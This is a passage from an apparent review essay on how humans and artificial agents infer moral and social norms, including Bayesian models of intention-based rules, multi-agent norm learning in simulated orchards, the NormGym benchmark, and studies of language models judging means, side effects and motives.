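| 50% | 39% | 6% |
| 80% | 48% | 29% |

As the size principle predicts, adults were more willing to extend the rule when the violators came from a larger group. If the rule applies to everyone, four violators are unlikely to all come from a small minority by chance, but they could easily all come from a large majority. In a second study with 120 children, the 7- and 8-year-olds showed the same pattern. The 5- and 6-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everybody, even when all four violators came from the 20% minority.

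Both adults and children inferred wide rules more often than the Bayesian learner did. Partington and colleagues suggest that people may start with a belief that norms apply broadly, or may give a wide rule extra weight once it fits the evidence. A shared starting belief can't explain the adults' answers by itself. It would have to favour the wide rule by about 240 to 1 to produce the 28% in the first row, but only by about 2 to 1 to produce the 48% in the last. It seems more likely that people learned less from the four examples than the formula implies, although averaging over people with very different starting beliefs could also produce this gradual change.

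Imperfect memory may contribute. Frank (2013) discusses three models of how learners pick up abstract rules, all built on the size principle. The simplest always learned the correct rule, so the second added memory noise to predict how well real learners would do. Someone learning the workshop's rule may likewise need many more than three examples to become as confident as odds of 27 to 1 would justify.

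### Where the expectation of act-based rules comes from

If people expect act-based rules before seeing any evidence, they could have learned this expectation, as Ayars and Nichols propose, or it could be innate. Most of the rules that anyone learns are act-based, so people could learn a general expectation about what rules are like. Such an expectation is called an overhypothesis, a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman.

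They ran three studies, each of which taught participants some rules and then tested what they made of a new one.

In the first study, participants learned either three act-based rules or three consequence-based rules. Those who learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think that a new rule forbade allowing an outcome as well as causing it.

The second study compared participants who had seen one consequence-based rule with participants who had seen three. Those who had seen three were more likely to expect another. One example should be enough to remind people that such rules exist, so the difference suggests that participants were treating each rule as further evidence.

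In the third study, participants read examples of laws that were either act-based or accident-based. The accident-based laws imposed strict liability, meaning a person breaks them regardless of what he intended or knew. Speeding laws often work this way, so a driver who misreads his speedometer is still guilty. Participants who had read about strict-liability laws were more likely to think that a new rule also covered accidents.

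An overhypothesis changes what a learner concludes from a new example. Suppose a learner starts out 90% sure that a workshop's next rule will be narrow, but only as firmly as if it had seen ten earlier rules. Under a standard formula for learning proportions, seeing one wide rule would lower this to 82%, and seeing three would lower it to 69%. If, after three wide rules, the learner sees one intentional violation of the new rule, which favors a narrow rule by 3 to 1, it will be 87% sure that the rule is narrow. Without the three wide rules, it would have been 96% sure.

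Three wide rules would have much less effect on a learner with more experience. An adult who had learned 200 rules, 180 of them narrow, would expect the next to be narrow with a probability of about 90%. The three wide rules would lower this to 88%, a change that a psychology experiment would be unlikely to detect. So the participants probably weren't pooling the new rules with all those they had learned since childhood. They may have treated the new rules as a separate group with its own proportion of narrow rules, as a visitor might treat the laws of an unfamiliar country.

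That would be a sensible way to learn, because different kinds of rule differ. *Wrong or merely prohibited* reports three experiments, each with about 400 people, on how people view strict-liability crimes. Participants thought ignorance excused these crimes less than crimes that require a guilty mind. They also judged the rules against strict-liability crimes to be more arbitrary, and gave more weight to the mere fact that someone had broken a rule, even when the harm was the same. A learner who kept separate expectations for such conventions and for moral rules could encounter strict parking laws without coming to expect a strict rule about hurting people.

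### Whether the bias is innate

Ayars and Nichols conclude that the bias for act-based rules might be learned. Their results show that evidence can shift the bias, but an innate bias could shift too. A child might be born expecting act-based rules and gradually discover that some rules are different. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to find out what children expect before they have learned many rules, or compare people who grew up with very different rules.

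Kupfer and colleagues review evidence that the weight people give to mental states varies with age, legal regime and culture, including cultures that regard other people's minds as opaque. A theory on which people learn what rules are like can accommodate this variation, but it could accommodate almost any pattern, since one can always suppose that people had the right experiences. Participants in these studies expected rules to be narrow about what counts as a violation but broad about who has to obey, and Partington and colleagues suggest that the second expectation may be an overhypothesis too. To test such explanations, researchers would have to count the rules and corrections that children encounter.

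Lopez thinks everyday experience may contain enough evidence for children to learn the distinction between doing harm and letting it happen. A child may get a harsher scolding for taking a classmate's cookie than for failing to share her own. After a few different incidents like this, she could infer the general distinction. May accepts that the size principle makes this inference reasonable, but doubts that explaining why people have act-based rules at all depends much on whether the preference for them is innate or learned. Nichols says such rules are easier to follow and enforce, and a nativist could use the same advantages to explain why evolution favoured them.

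The learning theory also assumes that the learner starts with a set of candidate rules and understands what it means to intend or allow an outcome. Nativists can reply that these concepts are the difficult part. The trolley model partly answers this objection because it defines intention through the structure of a plan, without moral terms. But the learner would still need a reason to consider rules about intentions rather than, say, rules about the day of the week.

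May suggests that machines could be used to test Nichols's theory. If artificial systems couldn't learn moral rules from the kind of evidence children get, that would count against the theory.

### Rules against carelessness

According to May, a theory of moral learning should explain wide rules as fully as narrow ones, because many of the wrongs people do each other are unintentional. His examples include unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. None of these involves strict liability. People resent them because they show a lack of care or respect.

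Rules against carelessness are harder to learn from violations than either a ban on intended harm or strict liability. Suppose that in 2 of the workshop's 4 kinds of accident, the worker should have checked the store room, and in the other 2 he couldn't have known about the goods. A carelessness rule, which leaves out only the blameless accidents, covers 10 cases, and strict liability covers 12, so each example that fits both favours the carelessness rule by only 1.2 to 1. It would take 19 such examples to reach 27 to 1, but a single blameless accident that the foreman excused could rule out strict liability.

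Knowing a rule's purpose would help a learner decide whether it covers accidents. *Learning social rules* argues that people can go beyond the narrowest rule that fits their examples by asking what purpose it serves and extending it to other cases where it would serve that purpose equally well, much as a legislature closes a loophole. If the workshop's rule exists to prevent sabotage, it need not cover accidents. If it exists to make people check where the water will go, it should cover careless accidents but not blameless ones. The commentary makes this point as a criticism. It says that learning narrow rules from examples makes sense for arbitrary rules and even for laws, but that moral rules should fit their purposes.

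May adds that the evidence in Nichols's theory consists mainly of what parents or society call a violation, which could be a poor guide to what is right. He also points out that people keep changing their moral views as adults. Many Americans came to accept gay relationships after people they loved came out. He thinks they were resolving an inconsistency in their attitudes, not responding to a better sample of violations. A learner that relies on the size principle can discover what the workshop forbids, but it would need some other method to decide whether those rules are right.

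### When the learner may be wrong about the intention

Participants in the experiments on act-based rules were told what the agent meant to do, so the studies show that people can learn whether a rule depends on intention once they know the intentions. Someone who watches a worker turn a valve has to infer the worker's intention, and so does a witness who reports it, as Levine and colleagues found in the case of Hank.

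Errors in these labels weaken the evidence. Suppose each label, "intentional" or "unintentional", is wrong with probability e. Under the narrow rule every violation is intentional, so an example gets the label "intentional" with probability 1 − e. Under the wide rule, a third of violations are intentional and two thirds are not, so the probability of that label is:

(1/3)(1 − e) + (2/3)e = (1 + e) ÷ 3

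Dividing the first probability by the second gives the strength of one example in favour of the narrow rule:

3(1 − e) ÷ (1 + e)

The same method shows how strongly an example labelled "unintentional" favours the wide rule.

| Error rate e | One "intentional" label, for the narrow rule | Three "intentional" labels, for the narrow rule | One "unintentional" label, for the wide rule |
|---|---|---|---|
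| 0 | 3 to 1 | 27 to 1 | Conclusive |
| 0.1 | 2.5 to 1 | 15 to 1 | 6.3 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 2 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

At an error rate of 0.5, the labels are no better than coin tosses, so the learner learns nothing from them, no matter how many examples it sees.

The last column shows a greater danger, which is trusting labels completely when 20% of them are wrong. With perfect labels, one unintentional violation rules out the narrow rule. A learner that assumes its labels are perfect will therefore reject a true narrow rule at the first mislabelled case, and the chance that this has happened after ten violations is 89%. The learner would then believe that the workshop punishes accidents, and no further examples would change that belief.

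The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely in both directions. But people tend to call a forbidden side effect intentional. If witnesses did this 82% of the time, as Knobe's participants did with the chairman, and made no other errors, an "intentional" label would favour the narrow rule by only about 1.1 to 1 over a rule that covers two side effects for every intended harm.

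A learner without labels for intention can use the trace instead. When the foreman reports that a worker broke the rule, the learner estimates how likely the worker's conduct would have been under each state of mind. In the flood with only one valve, the worker was equally likely to turn it under malice, foresight or ignorance, so the violation favours neither rule.

Under the narrow rule, the probability that the worker would pass up the harmless second drain is 0.95, the earlier figure for malice. Under the wide rule, which covers four cases of each kind, the probability is about 0.52, the average of 0.95 for malice, 0.10 for foresight and 0.50 for ignorance. The violation therefore favours the narrow rule by about 1.8 to 1. The learner would need six such violations to exceed the 27 to 1 that it could get from three reliable labels.

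### Learning without labelled violations

All these calculations assume that someone says the rule has been broken, but a trace contains no such statement. It may include a punishment, but a learner who sees incidents as they happen can't use the size principle in the same way. If a worker deliberately ruins goods and the foreman dismisses him, both the narrow and the wide rule predict the dismissal. The 3 to 1 advantage arises only when the learner receives examples chosen from the violations.

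A learner who sees all the incidents has better evidence, because it also sees which ones go unpunished. If the foreman regularly leaves accidents unpunished, the rule probably doesn't cover them, provided that he noticed them and would have punished them if it did. The learner still has to tell which incidents were accidents.

But people mostly follow rules, so an observer usually has only compliance to learn from. In simulations described in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), a learner often concluded that a norm didn't exist when other agents followed it only occasionally. An observer also learns little about accidents from compliance, since workers avoid ruining things on purpose whether the rule forbids only deliberate damage or accidental damage too.

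The learner may find out more from the precautions workers take. Under the wide rule, a worker has to pay even for accidents, so he has a stronger reason to look into the store room before he turns the valve. If 80% of workers would look when the wide rule applies and 40% when the narrow one does, each worker who looks is evidence for the wide rule by 2 to 1, and each who doesn't is evidence for the narrow rule by 3 to 1. However, considerate workers would look whichever rule applied, so the learner would first need to know how much the workers care about each other's goods.

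## Artificial agents that learn prohibitions by watching others

An observer learns most from seeing someone follow a rule when following it means giving something up. If a worker in a hurry takes a longer route to avoid a colleague's corner of the workshop, a rule against entering the corner would explain the detour. If several workers on different errands make the same detour, a shared rule is a better explanation than separate personal dislikes.

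Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, tested how people infer norms from what others do. They gave 200 Americans two stories. In one, a diner can return a tray or leave it behind, and in the other, a pedestrian can drop some paper or hold on to it. An onlooker can then object or keep quiet. Participants thought a norm was less likely to exist if the first person ignored it, but an objection from the onlooker raised their estimate again. They combined evidence from both people, which makes sense because a norm applies to both, whereas one person's wishes reveal little about another's.

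Tan and Ong compared models in which a norm changes what people want, affects their actions directly, or does both. The model with both effects had the highest average correlation with participants' answers, at 0.94, but the other two averaged 0.93 and 0.91. In the tray story, a model without norms also reached 0.94. The littering story is better evidence for including norms, since the model without them reached only 0.77 there, compared with 0.93 for the model with both effects.

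### What a norm is in a Markov game

Tan, whose name also appears as Tan Zhi-Xuan, later built artificial agents on the same idea with Ninell Oldenburg. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, the agents play a Markov game. At each step they all act, and the current state and their actions determine the probability of each next state. Each agent has its own rewards.

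A norm in this game is a function that takes an agent's history of states and actions and returns 0 if the agent complied and 1 if it broke the norm. A prohibition names a type of action and a forbidden result, such as moving onto a square that holds apples and belongs to someone else. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% dirty must clean it within 20 steps.

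The agents also mind breaking norms they believe in:

reward under norms = own reward − [the sum over all norms of P(norm) × cost of breaking it × 1 if this history breaks it, or 0 if not]

Obligations can take many steps to fulfil, which makes it hard to maximise this reward directly. The agents therefore switch between two ways of planning, and respect the prohibitions in both. Normally they collect rewards and ignore the obligations. When something triggers an obligation, they pursue its goal instead. An agent that is unsure which norms exist can obey only those it considers more than 95% likely. Alternatively, it can pick a set of norms at random according to its beliefs, obey that set for a while and then pick again.

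### Inferring norms from what others pass up

To learn the norms, an agent assumes shared compliance, meaning that everyone else plans to comply with the same norms and already knows what they are. This is often untrue, since the others may be learning too, but it spares the agent from inferring what each of them believes about the norms. It can then use Bayes' rule:

P(set of norms | actions) ∝ P(actions | planners who know and follow this set) × P(set of norms)

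The likelihood comes from planning and the softmax rule, as in the inverse planning models. The difficulty is the number of sets. The experiments used 68 candidate norms, and any combination of them could be in force, which gives 2 to the power of 68, or about 300 billion billion sets. The agent cannot plan under each of them, so it updates its belief in every norm separately:

P(norm | actions) ∝ P(actions | planners who follow only this norm) × P(norm)

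Suppose an agent does not take an apple it finds on someone else's land, and leaving the apple is worth 0.8 because the agent can soon find another. In the paper's settings, an apple is worth 1, breaking a prohibition costs 1, β is 1 and each norm starts with a probability of 5%. Without a ban, taking the apple is better by 0.2, and the agent leaves it with a probability of 0.45. With a ban, leaving it is better by 0.8, and the probability rises to 0.69. Each apple left alone therefore favours the ban by about 1.5 to 1, so 14 of them would raise the ban's probability from 5% to just above 95%.

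### What the simulated learner got right and wrong

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested this in an orchard adapted from Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of simulated worlds for several agents. Apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and more slowly as the river gets dirty. Each agent has a territory and one of three roles. Three experienced agents followed five norms while a fourth agent watched them for 300 steps.

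The learner acquired most of the five norms in that time. Methods that learn norms as habits, without planning, can take millions of steps. But this learner started with a list of candidate norms that included the correct ones, and with a reasonably accurate model of how the orchard worked.

The learner's main failure was on a farmer's duty to pay a cleaner in apples, which it gave an average confidence of only 0.4. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay, which was hard, and the learner often inferred that the duty didn't exist.

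It also learned many norms that nobody was following. By the end it had accepted 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it had accepted were real. That is roughly four real norms and nine false ones. For example, it accepted a norm against moving when the river was more than 55% dirty. The other agents never moved then because they cleaned the river before it got that dirty.

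Both mistakes come from judging behaviour without considering what the agent is trying to do. A farmer who chases a cleaner with an armful of apples is evidently trying to pay, and agents who never face a dirty river aren't choosing to stand still. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan conclude that better learners should recognise unintentional failures to comply and "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". Inferring intentions would therefore help even a learner of ordinary norms.

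The learner infers more false norms because it updates each norm separately. For example, a ban on moving when the river is over 30% dirty implies a ban when it is over 40% dirty. A learner using the size principle would treat these as competing hypotheses, but this learner compares each only with having no norm, so evidence for one never counts against the other.

### Whether the norms lasted

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan simulated six agents, two in each role, to see whether norms could persist after the agents who followed them were gone. Three agents knew the norms at the start. When an agent reached a fixed age, a novice with a 5% belief in every norm replaced it.

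The ban on eating too many apples survived three generations even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations did not reliably survive even when they lived for 600. A novice could learn its role's duties from only one other agent, but it could learn the ban from all five. The agents also picked a new set of norms to obey every 10 steps, so they often abandoned a duty halfway, which looked to an observer like having no duty.

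Learners who assume that others follow shared norms can also create norms where none existed. In another experiment, three learners tried out norms they were unsure of, and each mistook the others' trials for knowledge of the norms. The group often came to agree, but many of the resulting norms were useless. For example, a ban on moving while facing east apparently emerged in 6 of 13 runs. *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024), which applies Bayesian rule learning to medical norms, also warns that agents may learn useless or irrational norms this way.

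### Language models as newcomers

The norms in the orchard came from a fixed list, and none referred to beliefs or aims. Language models don't need such a list. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents propose norms in their own words and vote on them.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can infer an existing norm, using 50 arbitrary norms such as which door to use or what shape a queue should take. A newcomer spends 200 steps in a simulated café, shop or similar place, where others mostly follow the norm and a red cross marks anyone who breaks it. The newcomer then has to complete new tasks without breaking the norm.

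Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, succeeded in 55.3% of episodes in the place where it had learned the norm. Humans scored 88%, but that figure counts only the best performance among the roughly four people who tried each norm. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44% of episodes, and in 90.7% when it was told the norm, so its main difficulty was working out what the norm was.

Unlike the learner in the orchard, the language models learned little from watching. Their beliefs improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after others broke it, and hardly at all after others complied. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents must not move near members of another group. It saw 173 such moves go unpunished but revised this belief only when one of its own moves was penalised. Li and colleagues also trained a small model on related tasks. This raised its success rate from 0% to at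 most 13.7% but didn't make it learn more from other agents.

### What a rule about intentions would require

None of these systems learns a rule about intentions, so the analysis that follows is not a result from the papers. The workshop figures are invented.

To begin with, the rule has to refer to a plan. A norm in the orchard depends only on states and actions, so two agents with the same trace always get the same verdict. Such a norm couldn't distinguish the worker who needs the cloth to soak up the floodwater from the one who thinks the store room is large enough to hold it. A norm that forbids turning the valve only when the ruin of the cloth is a means needs the plan as a second input:

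norm(history, plan) = 1 if the plan includes the harm as a goal or a means, and 0 otherwise

*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) describes a method that takes some account of what agents intend. It works out which plan an agent is following, lists other plans for the same goal, and treats the steps that agents always avoid as possibly forbidden. Each norm applies within a task, so a norm might forbid passing through London only when the agent is travelling somewhere else. But a harm during a task would still get the same verdict whether or not it helped to complete the task.

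Their method also assumes that it can identify a single plan. A learner of rules about intentions has to carry its doubts about the plan into its belief about the rule:

P(trace | rule) = the sum over all beliefs and desires of P(trace | beliefs, desires, rule) × P(beliefs, desires)

Suppose 60% of workers think the store room can hold the water and 40% think they need the cloth. Without a ban, each worker turns the valve with probability 0.95. Under a ban on intended ruin, this falls to 0.05 for those who think they need the cloth, which makes the overall probability 0.59. If ten different workers all turn the valve, the evidence against the ban is about 117 to 1. A learner that always assumed the more likely plan would treat the ruin as a side effect in all ten cases and learn nothing about the ban.

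*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) uses a sum of this kind to represent preferences. Its method received 20 unlabelled routes across a small grid, half from an agent that liked grass and half from one that liked rocks. It correctly inferred that both agents had to avoid water, but it also banned ordinary squares that neither had any reason to visit. A learned ban may also not transfer to new surroundings. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that the constraint such methods learn from safe behaviour differs from the true set of failure states and depends on how the agent and its environment move.

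The learner must also know how someone who obeys a ban on intended harm would behave. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes an agent that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. The paper's proposed agent calculates the value of each action as if the person would stay put, so it sees no gain from pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short one.

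This calculation does not depend on the agent's intentions, so it avoids the circularity that can arise when an agent penalises its own intentions. However, it removes only the agent's reason to cause the harm, and the agent may still cause it as a side effect.

Farquhar and colleagues note that a simple penalty for pushing would also have worked in this example. So someone watching the agent take the long path couldn't tell which rule it was following. A learner needs to see situations in which the rival rules lead to different behavior.

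Suppose that turning the valve is better by 1.5 units, breaking a rule carries a penalty of 3, and β is 2. The table gives the probability that a worker turns the valve in each of two kinds of flood.

| Flood | No ban | Ban on causing ruin | Ban on intending ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The store room can hold the water | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The cloth has to soak up the water | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

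The two bans predict different behaviour in the first kind of flood, so seeing a worker turn the valve favours the ban on intending ruin by 19 to 1. If the learner is only 60% sure that the worker saw the ruin as a side effect, the ratio falls to about 12 to 1. Turning the valve is just as likely under no ban as under the ban on intending ruin, so the learner also needs to see workers leave the valve alone in the second kind of flood, where both bans predict that they will.

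Updating each norm separately would cause trouble here too. Suppose the learner started with a 5% belief in each ban and has seen only two workers, both of whom left the valve alone in the second kind of flood. Separate updates would raise both beliefs to 95%, the threshold for obeying a norm in the orchard, so the learner would obey both bans. It would then leave the valve alone even when the store room could hold the water, and the machines would flood. A learner that directly compared the two bans with each other and with no ban would put each ban at about 49%.

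## Language models as judges of intention

A learner comparing these bans needs to know whether each worker saw the ruin as a means or a side effect. A language model could supply that label by using a description of the flood, or the worker's own account of it, to infer what he meant to do.

### GPT-4 and Claude 2 on means and side effects

*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared people with GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both long since superseded. GPT-4 also wrote the stories by filling in a causal template. In the means version, the action causes the harm, which leads to the good result. In the side-effect version, the action causes both separately. The stories also varied whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether the agent acted or failed to stop someone else from acting. Each of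 the 50 scenarios had eight versions, for a total of 400 items.

In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, which would leave residents without it for a while and disappoint them. In half the versions, the city would have closed the park anyway.

A hundred people rated 80 of the items, all with mild harms, for how permissible the act was and whether the agent intended the harm. They rated the harm as more intended when it was a means, by 0.19 points on average, and when it was avoidable, by 0.33. They also rated the act as less permissible, by 0.09 and 0.24 respectively. Fränken and colleagues found no clear difference between causing the harm by acting and failing to prevent it. Both models' ratings showed the same pattern, but they matched people's ratings less closely for intention than for permissibility. The models often gave a neutral answer or the lowest possible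 rating for intention.

The items may partly explain why the difference between means and side effects was so small. Noor has to close the park to do the work, but the residents' disappointment doesn't help her, and she would renovate even if nobody minded. By the trolley model's test, the disappointment is a side effect even in the means version. When the city would have closed the park anyway, Ward and colleagues' definition implies that Noor doesn't intend the closure, since the park would close even if she did nothing. Fränken and colleagues offer other explanations, including that readers may have assumed someone else would renovate the park if Noor didn't.

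The study also doesn't show that the models worked out the plan. The means items contain the words "As a means to", so a model could respond to that phrase alone. GPT-4 couldn't reliably keep means and side effects apart when it wrote both versions together, so the researchers had it write them separately.

### Tests of newer models

Few tests of newer models deal with these distinctions, and none covers all of them. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tests how small open models judge foreseen side effects. It uses 80 stories like Knobe's about the chairman, half of which have helpful side effects. In one story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring, and the model rates from 0 to 10 how intentionally he caused the deaths. The table compares each model before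 and after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

| Model | Gap before fine-tuning | Harmful side effects, after | Helpful side effects, after | Gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

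In an earlier study, 22 people rated 20 of the same stories and gave averages of 7.62 and 4.47, a gap of 3.15. People let the norm influence what they call "intentional", and the largest Gemma model does so almost twice as much. A learner that took the model's labels literally would have a worse form of the problem described earlier.

Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning introduces the bias. But the original models rated nearly everything close to the middle of the scale, which could also mean that they hadn't interpreted the question correctly. The researchers also replaced the internal activity of one layer of each fine-tuned model with that of the original. This reduced the gap to between 0 and 0.03 and lowered average scores on general tests by only about 1 percentage point. The smaller gap doesn't make the labels accurate, since a model that gave every side effect a 5 would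 have no gap either.

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, studied how models and people judge the motives for an act that can be interpreted in several ways. In their story, a doctor learns of fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models and 867 people in two groups rated his character and motives on six-point scales. The table shows how much the ratings rose when he reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet. The human figures come from the smaller group.

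| Rater | Good character | Wish to help others | Hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.23 | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +2.60 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.21 | +2.15 | +0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.52 | −0.38 |

Both people and the models rated the doctor favorably for reporting fraud, but they differed on his motives. People rated him more dutiful and more hostile but no more eager to help, while every model rated him more eager to help. Checking a model's labels only against people's moral verdicts would miss this difference.

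Because the doctor is invented, nobody knows his real motive, and people may be too suspicious. But a learner in the workshop who relied on the models would start with a lower probability of malice than people do, and when conduct fits several aims equally well, that starting probability determines the answer.

A judge has to know what an agent could see to tell an accident from a foreseen harm, and language models have been weak at this. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions about other people's minds. The best models, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, got over 80% right overall. On questions about what someone else perceives, the median accuracy across models was only about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, although the human annotators agreed on the answers. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on a task about hidden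 emotions but 62% on one about how seeing leads to knowing, which most children master early. Tong and colleagues also report that accuracy was markedly lower on a new task, "Harmful Intention", than on similar tasks.

GPT-5.1 helped write the questions it answered, which may have raised its score. None of the three studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better on all these tests. No study presents the same harm in intended, foreseen and accidental versions.

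### Inverse planning with a language model inside

A language model can also play a smaller role, supplying numbers to an inverse planner that infers the agent's goal and beliefs. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes such a system. Like Baker and colleagues' model of the student choosing a food truck, it scores each combination of goal and belief by how well it fits everything the agent did.

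Suppose a workshop has two store rooms, each with its own valve, and flooding either would save the machines. A worker looks in room A and finds it empty, looks in room B and sees a colleague's goods, and then floods room B.

The system first lists the hypotheses, such as that the worker wants the goods ruined, wants to spare them or doesn't care. It then follows what he could have learned. A belief here is a list of places where something might be, so the system crosses off room A when he finds it empty and settles on room B when he sees the goods. At each step, the language model estimates how likely someone with that goal and belief would be to do what he did. The system multiplies the prior by all these estimates. With invented numbers, the result might be:

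| Goal | Prior | Opens A | Then opens B | Floods B | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruin the goods | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 94% |
| Save the machines and spare the goods | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Save the machines, indifferent to the goods | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1% |

The second door matters most because a considerate worker who had found an empty room had no need to look further, while one who wanted to ruin the goods still had to find them. But the language model might give 0.50 where the table has 0.05, on the grounds that a careful person checks both rooms. The probability that the worker wanted the goods ruined would then be 66%. With the hybrid, anyone can find the 0.50 and dispute it, which is harder when a model gives only a verdict.

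In practice, the system picks the hypothesis with the highest accumulated likelihood. This is risky when one hypothesis is rare, because likelihood alone ignores the priors. In the earlier example of the flood with a harmless second drain, the system would judge the worker malicious, although the priors make it more probable that he was ignorant.

Beliefs about where things are also can't separate the worker who thinks the store room can hold the water from the one who needs the cloth to soak it up, because both have the same belief about where the cloth is but different beliefs about what it will do. *AutoToM* (2025) is more flexible. It proposes a model of the agent's mind for each question, including which mental states to represent, and then adjusts that model. The trolley experiments gave the observer a finished diagram, so automating this step would fill a gap. Such a system could in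 principle include the worker's beliefs about what the cloth will do, if the language model proposed them.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) warns that deep learning systems may solve tasks about other minds by shortcuts. Adding a planner doesn't remove all of these. If a report says that the worker "sabotaged" the store room, a language model will probably rate that action as likely if the worker was malicious and unlikely otherwise. The planner will then use that rating to infer the worker's intention, so the witness's opinion gets counted as evidence of what the worker did.

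### What a stated reason adds

Asking the two workers who disagree about the cloth might tell them apart, which watching more of the same floods would never do. One would say that the room was big enough, and the other that he was counting on the cloth.

The strength of a worker's answer as evidence depends on what he stands to gain from it. Suppose 60% of workers think the room can hold the water, and 95% of those say so when asked. The workshop forbids using the cloth as a means, so 70% of the others say the same thing to avoid punishment. This excuse then raises the probability that it is true only from 60% to 67%. If only 5% of the others would say it falsely, perhaps because they were chatting before the flood and had no reason to lie, it would raise the probability to 97%. An admission is stronger evidence than the excuse. If a worker says at the hearing that he needed the cloth, there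 is an 80% chance that he did, even if 5% of those who thought the room was big enough say it too.

People can also be wrong about their own reasons without lying. The malicious worker who would have turned the valve either to save the machines or to ruin the goods may sincerely remember thinking only of the machines, and his behavior in other floods wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Other claims are easier to check. If someone says "I thought they had moved the goods on Friday", the learner can look up the delivery record and ask a colleague. If a worker says he thought the room could hold the water, he should be willing to flood it when the cloth is gone. A language model could help by picking these claims out of a long statement, which is a more modest task than deciding whether to believe them.

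Asking the language model to explain its verdict is a poor way to check that verdict. Wu and Dreher cite evidence that the reasons a model generates do not necessarily reflect the information that shaped its answer.

### Showing that a model reads conduct

The writer of a story has usually done much of the judging already. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) points out that writers of moral vignettes keep the details that matter, drop the rest and use verbs such as "steal" or "save". In the study, participants compared answers by six language models with answers by ordinary people, first on 12 published vignettes and then on 12 new ones that included irrelevant details and used less loaded language.

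On the published vignettes, four models were better than people at picking out what mattered morally, and none was worse. On the new vignettes, none was better and three were worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated win rate against the human answers fell from about 54% to about 41%. The new vignettes were also less tidy, so we can't tell from the experiment which change caused the drop. Kilov and colleagues also chose the best human answer to each vignette, which made the comparison harder for the models.

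Models' familiarity with published experiments is a serious problem. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) puts models in the place of participants in Knobe's chairman and lieutenant experiments, whose results are widely published. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that such familiarity can distort predictions. In its experiment, models predicted where people would expect a girl to look for her violin after her sister had moved it and rearranged the containers. Between 46% and 62% of GPT-5's reasoning traces mentioned research findings, such as that 80–90% of people choose the original container. GPT-5 predicted that 80–85% of people would choose it, but only 59–71% did.

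A better test would use new cases and vary the conduct and the wording separately. For example, a worker who certainly knew about his colleague's goods could either have only one valve to turn or choose not to use a harmless drain. For each case, one version of the report could say that he "turned the valve" and another that he "wrecked his colleague's stock".

| What happened | Neutral report | Loaded report |
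|---|---|---|
| Only one valve | 10% | 10% |
| Harmless drain available | 51% | 51% |

Given the earlier numbers, a judge who uses only the conduct would give these probabilities of malice. If a judge relied on wording, the answers would differ between the columns but hardly at all between the rows. Versions in which the worker did or didn't pass the open door would test for accidents in the same way, as long as the report gave only his route and the building's layout, without saying what he noticed or knew.

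The test would also need correct answers that don't come from other observers, who may share the model's presumptions. Researchers could generate the reports from simulated agents with known goals and beliefs, or give people secret goals in a game and record what they do. Some cases should be ties, like the first flood with its single valve, where all three kinds of worker act alike. The researchers would have to tell the model beforehand how common each kind of worker is in the test. The model should answer with probabilities, which in a tie should match those frequencies.
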